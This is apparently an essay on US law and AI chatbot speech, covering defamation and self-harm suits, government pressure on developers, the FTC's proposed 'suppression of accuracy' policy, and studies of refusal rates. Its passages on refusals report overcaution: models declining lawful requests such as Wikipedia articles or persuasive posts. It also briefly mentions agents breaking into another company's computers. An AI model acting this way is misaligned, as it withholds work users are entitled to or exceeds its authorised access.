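Defamation suits have had mixed results. *Walters v. OpenAI* arose after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company warned users about errors, the journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Meta settled a suit by Robby Starbuck in August 2025 and made him an adviser on political bias in its AI. Starbuck is also suing Google.

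Defamation is unprotected speech, but Lyons (2026) points out in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that a plaintiff may still have trouble proving fault. Courts often ask what the speaker knew, and a model has no knowledge or intentions in the usual legal sense. Henderson and colleagues would therefore judge the design instead, holding a developer liable for a false statement only if the developer had not followed standard practices for preventing such errors. This is close to the negligence rule in the example, and it would reward developers for improving a model rather than for avoiding whole subjects.

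Lawsuits over self-harm have drawn more publicity than legal rulings. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* settled before a jury could decide whether the chatbot's design caused a boy's death. Lyons thinks Garcia's claims about missing safeguards were really about what the chatbot said and would probably have failed under strict scrutiny.

Tone also expects most such claims to fail, relying on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people ate poisonous mushrooms that a guidebook described as safe, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Another appeals court used similar reasoning to reject a mother's suit against the makers of Dungeons & Dragons over her son's suicide.

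*Winter* is a weaker precedent for developers than it first appears. Putnam had neither written nor edited the guide, so it resembled a bookseller much more than a developer does when its own model composes the advice. Every reader also got the same guide, while a chatbot responds to what a particular person has just told it. Tone concedes that cases are harder when a chatbot coaches a user through a harmful act, but he replies that a developer serving enormous numbers of people cannot foresee what each will do. That reply is less convincing when people have repeatedly warned the company about the same pattern.

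### Whether liability has made models refuse more

The most detailed study is *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, by Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025). During the summer of 2025, they repeatedly asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. OpenAI's GPT-5 declined to repeat the article on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations that followed those against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, citing allegations that "could be defamatory". It offered a neutral overview instead.

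The refusal looks like collateral censorship because it withheld a documented account of alleged abuse over a supposed legal risk. Dai and colleagues doubt that repeating Wikipedia exposes OpenAI to much liability. They also warn that the stated reason may not be the real one, because models learn such explanations in training. The refusal might reflect a deliberate legal policy or general caution around accusations.

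They also found that GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion rose from zero to 20% in the week of September 2, 2025, because it began refusing two pages. The older GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% soon afterwards. To check whether this was chance, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 some articles 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated article on skilled workers. On September 3, Texas legislators passed a bill allowing private suits against people who distribute abortion medication.

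The timing is only weak evidence that liability caused the change. OpenAI announced no policy change, and Dai and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. The bill targeted people who supply pills, not companies whose models repeat encyclopaedia articles, and GPT-5's refusals referred to dangerous procedures and dosages rather than lawsuits. The case does show that a model can become more restrictive without any public explanation.

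Blocks on individual names are more direct evidence. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped expose. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write his name. It did the same with Jonathan Turley, a law professor against whom it had invented an accusation of sexual harassment. OpenAI did not explain most of these blocks, but they are what one would expect under liability after notice. Blocking Hood's name kept ChatGPT from repeating the false story, but also from telling users that he was the whistleblower.

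Companies have also announced restrictions after being sued. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. Three weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even for creative writing. In October he acknowledged that the company's caution about mental health had made ChatGPT less useful to many users who had no mental health problems. That month Character.AI said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

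As a result, a teenager writing a serious short story about suicide has lost access to lawful help. But liability was only one of the pressures on these companies. Regulators were investigating, newspapers were reporting on the deaths, and staff presumably wanted to prevent more of them. A better test of liability's effect would compare the same model's answers in places with different liability rules, or before and after an important judgment. xAI's statement that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota is useful evidence because a restriction that applies only where a new law applies is hard to attribute to the company's general values.

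### Collateral censorship or ordinary deterrence

A developer that restricts its model for fear of lawsuits may be responding to liability as the law intends. Carmakers improve brakes partly because they would have to pay for crashes, and nobody calls that censorship. Wu's theory supports this view if the chatbot's words are the developer's own. Under that theory, a speaker who holds back for fear of liability is censoring itself, and should have the same defences as other speakers but no special immunity. Wu adds that the law should usually treat a company as the speaker when it presents a message as its own. That describes most chatbot answers, which appear under the developer's brand with no other author named.

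The lack of a separate author is the clearest difference from *Smith*. This difference matters less when the user is the author, as when someone asks a chatbot to edit an article accusing a landlord of fraud. If the developer blocks that request because it fears a libel suit, it suppresses another person's speech. The virology student loses only access to an explanation, but *Smith* still offers some support, because the Court was mainly worried about what the public could read.

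Developers also profit from answering, as the bookseller did from selling books, but they lose almost nothing by refusing most individual questions. A company that sells a medical or legal assistant, however, would ruin its product by refusing the riskiest questions, because those are the ones its customers pay to have answered. It therefore has a strong reason to make those answers accurate and to charge enough to cover the cost of mistakes.

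A developer worried about liability can change what its model writes, whereas a bookseller worried about a book could only stock it or leave it out. The developer can train the model to express uncertainty, have it quote reliable sources, or test it on the questions that have caused trouble. This is the best argument for treating liability as ordinary deterrence, because liability may lead to a better answer rather than no answer. But Henderson and colleagues stress that no existing technique removes the risk completely. They worry that strict defamation rules would produce models that output only positive statements about people, or nothing at all, and such a model might leave out true information about a sexual predator.

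Developers cannot review each answer before the user sees it, and Tone predicts that they will therefore block entire subjects. A carmaker can't supervise every journey either, so it tests the design, watches for patterns of accidents and recalls faulty models. A developer can do much the same. The comparison works better for errors that recur, such as a wrong dose that the model gives in thousands of conversations, than for a false accusation against one obscure person, which testing is unlikely to reveal.

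Whether a refusal is deterrence or collateral censorship therefore depends partly on what else the developer could have done. If it could have corrected the dangerous answers at reasonable cost and kept the useful ones, liability gives it good reason to do that. If it cannot tell dangerous answers from useful ones and is liable for every mistake, it will probably block both. The share of blocked questions that are harmless is good evidence of which has happened. So is whether it blocks text that users wrote themselves, since that silences someone other than the developer.

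Collateral censorship also requires a legal threat. The refusal to write lawful sexual fiction does not qualify if the developer merely dislikes the material or wants to reassure advertisers. Neither does Anthropic's virology filter, unless the company adopted its wide safety margin because of liability rather than concern about an attack. A statute that made developers pay for any biological attack their models had assisted would supply that threat. Almost none of the questions students ask would contribute to an attack, but the possible damages would be so large that a developer might reasonably block them all.

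Even real collateral censorship can be acceptable. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed the government to convict a distributor who knew what his material contained but not that it was legally obscene. As Wu notes, this rule must lead cautious sellers to drop some lawful pornography, and the Court did not seem troubled. People may also accept a rule that stops chatbots from encouraging suicidal teenagers to kill themselves, even if it blocks some harmless conversations. A court could reduce this overblocking by asking whether the developer had trained its model to recognise a crisis and direct the user to help. A developer that had done so could then keep letting its model help people write fiction about suicide.

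## Government pressure on what AI systems may say

An official may be able to suppress particular speech without a statute or lawsuit by contacting the company that carries it, if the company fears what the official will do next. Lawyers call this informal pressure "jawboning," and it can make the government responsible for a restriction that looks private.

In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a case about nursing homes, the Supreme Court held that a private decision counts as the state's only if the state coerced it or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the state's. A person silenced through informal government pressure on a company usually sues the official, because the First Amendment already binds officials. Suing the company would require proving that it had become a state actor.

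### Persuasion and coercion

Government officials may try to persuade a company to adopt their views. A senator can call a chatbot biased and urge its developer to retrain it, but may not threaten to use government power if the developer declines.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island set up a commission "to encourage morality in youth", which sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered unsuitable for under-18s. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of these notices. They included thanks in advance for the firm's cooperation, a reminder that the commission could recommend prosecutions, and a statement that the police had the list. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. The firm stopped taking orders for the listed titles, including the bestselling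 novel *Peyton Place*, and sent staff to collect unsold copies from shops.

The commission had no power to ban anything, and the state argued that it was only giving legal advice. The Court called that argument naive. Silverstein was free to ignore the notices, but the Court wrote that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The state's attorney general admitted that several of the listed books were not legally obscene.

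The Court also let the publishers sue, although the notices had gone only to distributors. It reasoned that a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court, while the publisher of a suppressed book has a lot at stake. An answer that a model never writes has no publisher, so when an official pressures a developer, there may be nobody who both knows about the pressure and has a motive to object.

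*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that supervises insurers. The agency had found that some insurance policies sold through the NRA, the gun-rights group, broke state law. According to the NRA, Vullo told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. She also sent letters urging insurers and banks to consider how dealing with the NRA might harm their reputations.

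The Court unanimously let the suit go ahead. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains that the Court assumed the allegations were true because it was reviewing a dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), the Court distinguished attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce". To tell them apart, courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Real violations by the insurers did not excuse Vullo, because she could not use her power to punish them in order to hurt the NRA's advocacy. The NRA still did not get damages. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

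### Proving that the government caused it

During the pandemic, White House officials repeatedly and sometimes angrily urged social media companies to remove posts about vaccines, while other agencies flagged posts about Covid-19 and elections. Two states and five users sued and won an injunction. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out the injunction by six votes to three, without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone.

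Justice Barrett's majority opinion concerned standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The platforms had begun restricting Covid misinformation before much of their contact with officials, and they had their own reasons to do it. A plaintiff therefore had to connect a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's restriction of that plaintiff's speech. Jill Hines, a health activist whose posts Facebook had restricted, had the strongest case for standing, but the majority considered most of the links she drew tenuous. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that they were likely to suffer the same kind of injury again soon. Justice Alito, dissenting for three justices, thought Hines had shown enough and warned that officials would learn from the decision that they could get away with coercion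 if it was sophisticated enough.

The plaintiffs also argued that they had lost the chance to hear other people. The majority accepted that listeners can sue, but only if they have a concrete, specific connection to the speaker, as the professors in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* had with the man they invited. This test is hard to apply to chatbot users because it is unclear who the speaker is, although a subscriber whose question was refused has a more specific complaint than someone who might have read a deleted post.

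In April 2026 a federal judge in Chicago found the link between government pressure and platforms' removals that was missing in *Murthy*. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group where people reported sightings of immigration agents, and Mark Hodges's company made Eyes Up, an app for storing videos of immigration enforcement. In October 2025 Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Facebook had acted after "outreach" from the Justice Department. She also said that Apple had removed ICEBlock, a similar app, because the department demanded it.

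Judge Jorge Alonso granted Rosado and Hodges a preliminary injunction, finding that they were likely to win. Both companies had reviewed the material and left it up, then removed it after officials contacted them. Officials had also spoken publicly of prosecuting people who made such tools. In *Murthy* the government could say that the platforms had been moving toward removal anyway, but here it had publicly taken credit for the removals. The ruling is preliminary and binds no other court, and the plaintiffs would have had much less evidence if officials had been more discreet.

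### The government as a customer

The federal government also buys AI, and a customer can usually specify what it wants. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking" in answering factual questions. Neutrality means that the developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lists ideas that the administration considers distortions, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

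That December, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which explained how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and they must write the two principles into contracts. They judge compliance mostly from documents, such as the developer's acceptable-use policy and a description of the model. They must also have a way for employees to report bad answers.

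Most of this is probably lawful, because the government is choosing its own words when, for example, a department uses a chatbot to draft letters. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation oppose the administration's wider policy but accept that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government itself buys.

The limit comes from *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the condition because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme. By the same reasoning, an agency may insist on a neutral assistant for its own staff but may not refuse a contract because the company's public chatbot discusses systemic racism. In practice, though, a developer may give the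 public the version the government ordered, because maintaining a second one costs money. A court would be unlikely to call that coercion if the company did it only to save money.

### The FTC's argument about suppressed accuracy

A regulator can reach companies that never sell to the government. In Executive Order 14365, signed the same day M-26-04 came out, Trump directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The agency missed its 90-day deadline by almost four months. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, which the FTC (2026) said its commissioners had approved 2–0.

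The statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Since the 1980s, the FTC has considered a practice deceptive if it involves a representation, omission or act likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect the consumer's decisions.

The FTC begins by arguing that AI companies have advertised their systems, explicitly and by implication, as aiming for the best answer current technology allows. It quotes Anthropic describing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI calling Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". Consumers who accept this message, the FTC argues, reasonably expect a system to pursue their goals and no hidden ones.

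Under the FTC's proposed policy, a company deceives users when it deliberately steers an AI system towards an objective they did not ask for and would not expect. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, cites the FTC's example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". Ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, do not count as deception unless the company misrepresents how common they are. Inside Privacy (2026), another law firm's blog, adds that the FTC's examples of steering include changing answers in response to political or public pressure. Read literally, this could include changes made in response to pressure from the FTC itself.

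To show materiality, the agency points to how much people rely on chatbots' answers. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) notes that the agency's statement cites a magazine column for the figure that over 90 percent of users do no further fact-checking. If people act on what a chatbot tells them about medicine or money, a hidden objective could affect their decisions.

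A company can avoid liability by disclosing what it prioritises. The disclosure must be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the system departs from what users would otherwise expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

The FTC had received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal on August 31, 2026, a month after comments closed. Even a final version would not have the force of law. The FTC would have to bring a case and persuade a court to accept the statement's interpretation of Section 5.

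### Viewpoint, prior restraint and disclaimers

The objection best supported by the documents is that the FTC is taking sides. Besides "historical injustices", the statement warns of companies that put accuracy second to "so-called 'equity'". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation trace this language to the list of disfavoured ideas in Executive Order 14319. They argue that a list the government may use when deciding what to buy becomes viewpoint discrimination when a regulator applies it to everyone. CyberScoop also found an imbalance in the statement's examples. Anthropic, which has clashed with the administration over military uses of its models, appears in more than half a dozen footnotes, many of them presented as examples of bias. The statement does not mention Elon Musk's open interventions in Grok's answers on subjects such as race relations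 in South Africa.

A neutral version would still have trouble. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue in *Comments of TechFreedom* that the FTC cannot police promises of objectivity without policing objectivity itself. In 2004 campaigners asked the agency to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" deceived viewers. The FTC's chairman declined because he saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the news. The agency also pursued encyclopaedia publishers, which had promised impartiality and the sum of human knowledge, over their sales practices but not over bias. These examples show what past officials thought wise, and no court had to decide whether they could have gone further. But the Supreme Court has since said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression.

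The three advocacy groups also call the statement a prior restraint. They rely on *Bantam Books*, in which a Rhode Island commission sent notices that had no legal force but suppressed books before any court had ruled on them. The comparison is strained because the commission named particular titles and the police followed up, while the FTC has described a kind of conduct and has not named any answer that a model must stop giving. Agencies also often announce how they intend to enforce a law. The argument would be much stronger if FTC staff privately told developers which answers worried them.

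The disclaimer is easier to challenge. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. A notice that a model puts ideology ahead of accuracy is neither factual nor uncontroversial, at least to a developer that thinks its model is accurate. In practice, the FTC would be asking the company to present the agency's criticism as its own view. The Washington Legal Foundation usually defends businesses against regulation, and its *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) says that adding compelled speech to speech regulation only adds a second constitutional violation.

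Public Knowledge and its co-signatories would rather require companies to publish existing information, such as the sources of a model's training data or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation begins). Publishing the system prompt shows readers how a company tried to steer its model without requiring the company to call the result biased. But much of a model's behaviour comes from training, which the system prompt does not reveal.

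### The best defence of the proposal

The proposal looks better in the FTC's legal analysis than in its examples. Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the agency's previous chair, points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that the analysis concerns what companies claim about their models, not what the models write. A developer may make its chatbot as progressive or conservative as it likes, provided it does not tell customers otherwise. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and a company that sells a chatbot should have to describe it truthfully.

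Consumers also have a stake, because few can notice an AI system's hidden objective for themselves. In its comment *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a foreign-policy think tank, cites Pew Research Center research finding that people who see an AI summary in search results click on its sources only about 1 percent of the time. Even Szóka and colleagues accept that the FTC could act against a chatbot that recommends products because of an undisclosed payment.

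The FTC can also prove a case without deciding which opinions are correct. Suppose a company advertises that it never adjusts answers about elections but internally instructs its model to favour one party. The FTC would only need to compare the promise with the instructions. Anthropic's original practice of secretly weakening Claude Fable 5's answers about AI development would be a fair test of the theory because it had nothing to do with left-right politics. The company disclosed the practice only deep in a technical document, a form of disclosure the FTC says is inadequate.

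The proposal goes beyond cases like these because it does not require a specific promise. It treats nearly all AI marketing as an implied promise of freedom from ideology, and silence as breaking that promise. Moriarty notes that the FTC refused to go that far in an earlier case, *International Harvester*, fearing that treating pure omissions as deceptive would expand the concept of deception "virtually without limits". In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the free-market R Street Institute shares the agency's worries about state regulation but opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech-policing".

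The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has not applied the theory evenly either. He previously dissented when the agency referred a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department, saying the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. That complaint is not public, so he may have had good reasons. But at around the same time, several states were suing the company for advertising the chatbot as safe for teenagers when it allegedly told them how to hide alcohol and drugs from their parents. The promise of safety in those suits is easier to check than an implied promise to be free of ideology.

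### The claim about Colorado

The FTC names one state law, Colorado's original AI Act, as a possible cause of deception. The act required companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how automated systems treat people in areas such as hiring and lending. xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. Later that month a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law. Colorado then replaced it with a narrower act that takes effect in January 2027. The FTC says the new version "poses many of the same concerns", because a developer could still be liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its system.

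The FTC argues that a developer facing this liability will alter accurate outputs to even out results between groups. In its view, a developer that doesn't disclose the change deceives its customers, and obeying state law doesn't excuse the deception. The FTC adds that federal law displaces a state law that requires a company to deceive.

That last point is correct but has little to do with Colorado. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories say that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception. By the FTC's own account, a company could obey both state and federal law by telling users what it had changed. Moriarty thinks the FTC must therefore argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purposes of federal law, a doctrine that Ferguson called "incoherent" when he was a lawyer for Virginia. The statement says only that state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts"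 with a federal scheme, and does not settle whether Colorado's law conflicts with one.

The theory deserves less attention than the worry behind it, which is that developers may withhold useful answers if a state makes them liable for unequal results. This is the collateral censorship problem again. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that urges the FTC to show restraint, agrees that the agency was right to draw attention to the free speech problems in state laws. But a law about who gets a loan mostly regulates decisions, so it raises few of these problems unless the state extends it to what a chatbot tells people about race or sex. A developer could challenge that use of the law in court without relying on Section 5.

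### Letters, subpoenas and investigations

State attorneys general can apply pressure without a new statute, because most can investigate businesses under their states' consumer protection laws. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records about how the companies chose what their models said, and suggested that biased answers might be consumer fraud and might cause the companies to lose their legal immunity.

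These letters look coercive under the factors in *Vullo*. Bailey had power over the companies, he named possible penalties, and his complaint was about an opinion. No fact makes one ranking of presidents accurate, so consumer law had no false statement to correct.

In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general from both parties sent AI companies a letter warning about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, such as those that encourage a user's paranoia or self-harm. They asked for independent audits and better safeguards. This was also pressure to change what models write, and it came from officials with the power to sue. It was much easier to justify, because the officials were responding to injuries and did not favour any political view. A company could still overreact by refusing to discuss mental illness at all.

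In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies that run consumer chatbots to report on their safety practices, data handling and ways of making money. PPC Land describes the inquiry as focused on child safety. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible consumer protection violations, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

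None of this shows that the FTC is trying to suppress an opinion. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers that summer, which gave a consumer agency an obvious reason to ask about safety promises. But *Vullo* shows that a legitimate investigation can also serve as leverage. A developer that has read the FTC's accuracy proposal and is now handing the agency documents may decide that this is a poor time to defend its model's answers about racism.

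Courts can stop an investigation that officials use as punishment. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demands for documents from a liberal media watchdog, because the demands were probably retaliation for its reporting on Musk's platform X. The watchdog wanted to fight the demands in court, but an AI company with government contracts and many other matters before the same officials may prefer to settle.

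### When an order to lift a restriction is censorship

Officials who put pressure on AI companies often say they are fighting censorship. The FTC's statement quotes a White House policy that AI should not be used "to silence or censor lawful expression or dissent". If a private company's refusal can be censorship, ordering the company to stop refusing seems like a way to end that censorship.

Governments sometimes remove a legal threat that restricts what AI systems say. A legislature that repeals its own ban on a kind of answer lets developers choose whether their models give it. If American diplomats persuaded Thailand to stop enforcing its law on insulting the king, a developer that had been worried about that law could let its model write a flyer that might violate it.

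Ordering a private developer to drop its own rule is different, because the threat comes from the government. Microsoft received one of Bailey's letters even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents. If Microsoft had responded by making the chatbot answer, a ranking with Trump at the bottom would have invited the same accusation of fraud that the other companies faced, so the only safe answer would have been one that Bailey liked. Users would have been less free to get an honest answer, even though the chatbot refused less often.

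The same can happen with a rule that names no politician. A developer may tell its model to present several sides of a dispute about policing. If a regulator calls that a distortion and demands the "accurate" answer, the developer has to replace its own judgment with the regulator's, and readers lose the arguments on the other side. This harms readers even if only users have speech rights. A model can therefore be more censored than another even if it says more.

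Whether a government order to an AI developer counts as censorship should depend on what it leaves officials to decide. A rule requiring developers to tell users when a filter has blocked something does not change what the filter blocks. An order to stop blocking virology questions would force Anthropic to supply information that it considers dangerous, which is a serious burden on the company but does not favour anyone's politics. The risk of censorship is greatest with an order to stop "ideological" steering, because the official who enforces it decides which ideas are ideological.

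### Evidence that a refusal was coerced

If a chatbot starts refusing to compare presidents on antisemitism after an attorney general sends a letter, the timing alone does not show that the letter caused the change.

It would help if the official had asked for that change, or something close to it, and had mentioned a penalty. General complaints about bias would be weaker evidence, since a company could respond to them in many ways. The best evidence would be the company's own records, such as an email citing the letter as the reason, or a new training rule that staff wrote the day after a call with the official's office. In *Bantam Books*, Silverstein testified that he had complied to avoid going to court. AI companies seldom volunteer such testimony, and when they do, it can support both sides. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to Congress that the Biden administration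 had repeatedly pressured the company over Covid posts, but also that "it was our decision whether or not to take content down".

Outsiders can also run tests. If an older version of the model still answers through the developer's programming interface, the change came with a later version. If rival models whose developers received no letter still answer, an industry-wide trend is a less likely explanation. A restriction that covers only the subject of the official's complaint, and not similar questions, points to outside pressure. Researchers should repeat each question many times, because a model may refuse once by chance.

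By these standards, most of the refusals that people complain about have not been shown to result from government pressure. Nobody has shown that an official contacted Google about flyers against the King of Thailand. No official is known to have asked OpenAI to make GPT-5 refuse encyclopaedia articles on abortion. Anthropic had its own reasons for blocking virology, as the platforms in *Murthy* had for removing Covid posts. The clearest case is Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5. The Commerce Department's letter obviously caused it, and the dispute is about whether the government was regulating speech.

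Even a user with good evidence may have no remedy. Courts rarely allow damages against federal officials for violating the First Amendment, so the user would need an injunction. Under *Murthy*, that requires a real risk of the same thing happening again, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the case is heard. Training also makes responsibility harder to trace than it was for a deleted post. Facebook could say which group it had disabled and when, but a developer that tells its staff to make a model "less controversial" after a difficult meeting with federal officials may not know which answers the model no longer gives.

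## Refusals under a company's own policy

Developers also refuse lawful requests when no official has complained and no statute applies. A company may want a model that schools will buy, or it may not want to produce pornography. The user who asked for legal sexual fiction received this kind of refusal. Some people who ask for cruel jokes or a one-sided post about a contested social question receive it too.

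Some restrictions protect a brand. An airline that stops its customer-service bot from discussing the weather deprives passengers of little, because they came to ask about flights. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), researchers at the think tank The Future of Free Speech, left such single-purpose bots out of their study of chatbots and free expression for a similar reason. A general assistant is different because people ask it about everything, including the company that made it. In early 2025, critics accused xAI of having its chatbot, Grok, ignore sources critical of President Trump and of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. If they were right, someone who asked Grok about Musk would have had no reason to suspect that the answer left anything out.

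### What developers promise

Leading developers say they want fewer needless refusals. OpenAI announced in February 2025 that it would give more weight to "intellectual freedom", and its Model Spec allows comic roasts on request. Anthropic's constitution lists refusing to engage with fiction among the faults of an over-cautious model. Google said it had worked to make Gemini 2.5 refuse fewer benign requests. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3.

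None of these companies has promised that its models will write whatever is lawful. The companies also choose their own test questions, so Meta's 2% depends on what Meta asked. The promises are still useful to users because they suggest that a model's refusal to write a joke may be a mistake rather than company policy.

### How often models refuse

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent the same 64 requests to eight models between August 26 and September 10, 2025. All the requests concerned lawful but disputed positions on questions such as whether transgender athletes should compete in professional women's tournaments, or whether Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. The researchers asked for supporters' arguments for a position in 24 requests and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined outright or contradicted the request,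 but not if it complied and added counterarguments.

| Model | Arguments supplied | Facebook posts written | All requests met | Same company, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
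| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

The six American and French models always supplied the arguments for a position. When they refused to help write a persuasive post, the user could still read those arguments and write it unaided. The two Chinese models refused to supply some arguments, always on subjects that are sensitive in China, so government rules are a more likely explanation for those refusals than company preference.

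Small differences in the table mean little. The researchers sent each request once, in English, and the gap between Llama 4 and Gemini is only three requests. They also chose the topics themselves and used fewer requests in 2024. Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages do not describe current products. The large gap between arguments and posts is harder to dismiss because it appears in models from several companies.

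Dai and colleagues, who asked models only to repeat Wikipedia text, found far fewer refusals. Their 3,121 passages mostly cover topics that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, studies. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across models. GPT-5 refused less than the older GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. But in August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material related to Israel, and OpenAI did not announce the change. A low average can therefore hide a sudden change on one subject, and a researcher who tests a model only once will miss it.

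A model can also fail to do what the user asked without refusing. In a chapter of the Future of Free Speech study, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University turned 50 news headlines into 264 opinion questions. They asked four models to answer each question both "yes" and "no", and to write a social media post for each side. Each model produced 1,056 texts and never refused outright. But when asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 argued "yes" 22% of the time, compared with 6% for Grok 4 and 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one case, DeepSeek was supposed to argue that event organisers need not always put safety first, but it wrote that organisers who neglect safety "are playing with fire".

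Some of these reversals may be measurement errors. Greene and Shapiro used GPT-4o to judge which side each post took, and its judgments were 89% accurate when checked against human readers. That error rate alone can't explain why two models reversed so much more often than the other two. A model may also have failed to follow an awkward instruction, since arguing "no" sometimes meant arguing against something almost everyone favours. The figures show that models often did not write what the researchers requested, but they don't show that any company wanted that result.

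### The case against calling it censorship

Because the developer is a private company, its refusal does not violate the First Amendment under *Halleck*, but it could still wrong someone.

A developer that deliberately bans sexual content can convincingly argue that declining to write it is the developer's own choice. Nobody thinks a human ghostwriter who turns down erotica has censored the client. The argument is not convincing when the refusal is one that nobody intended.

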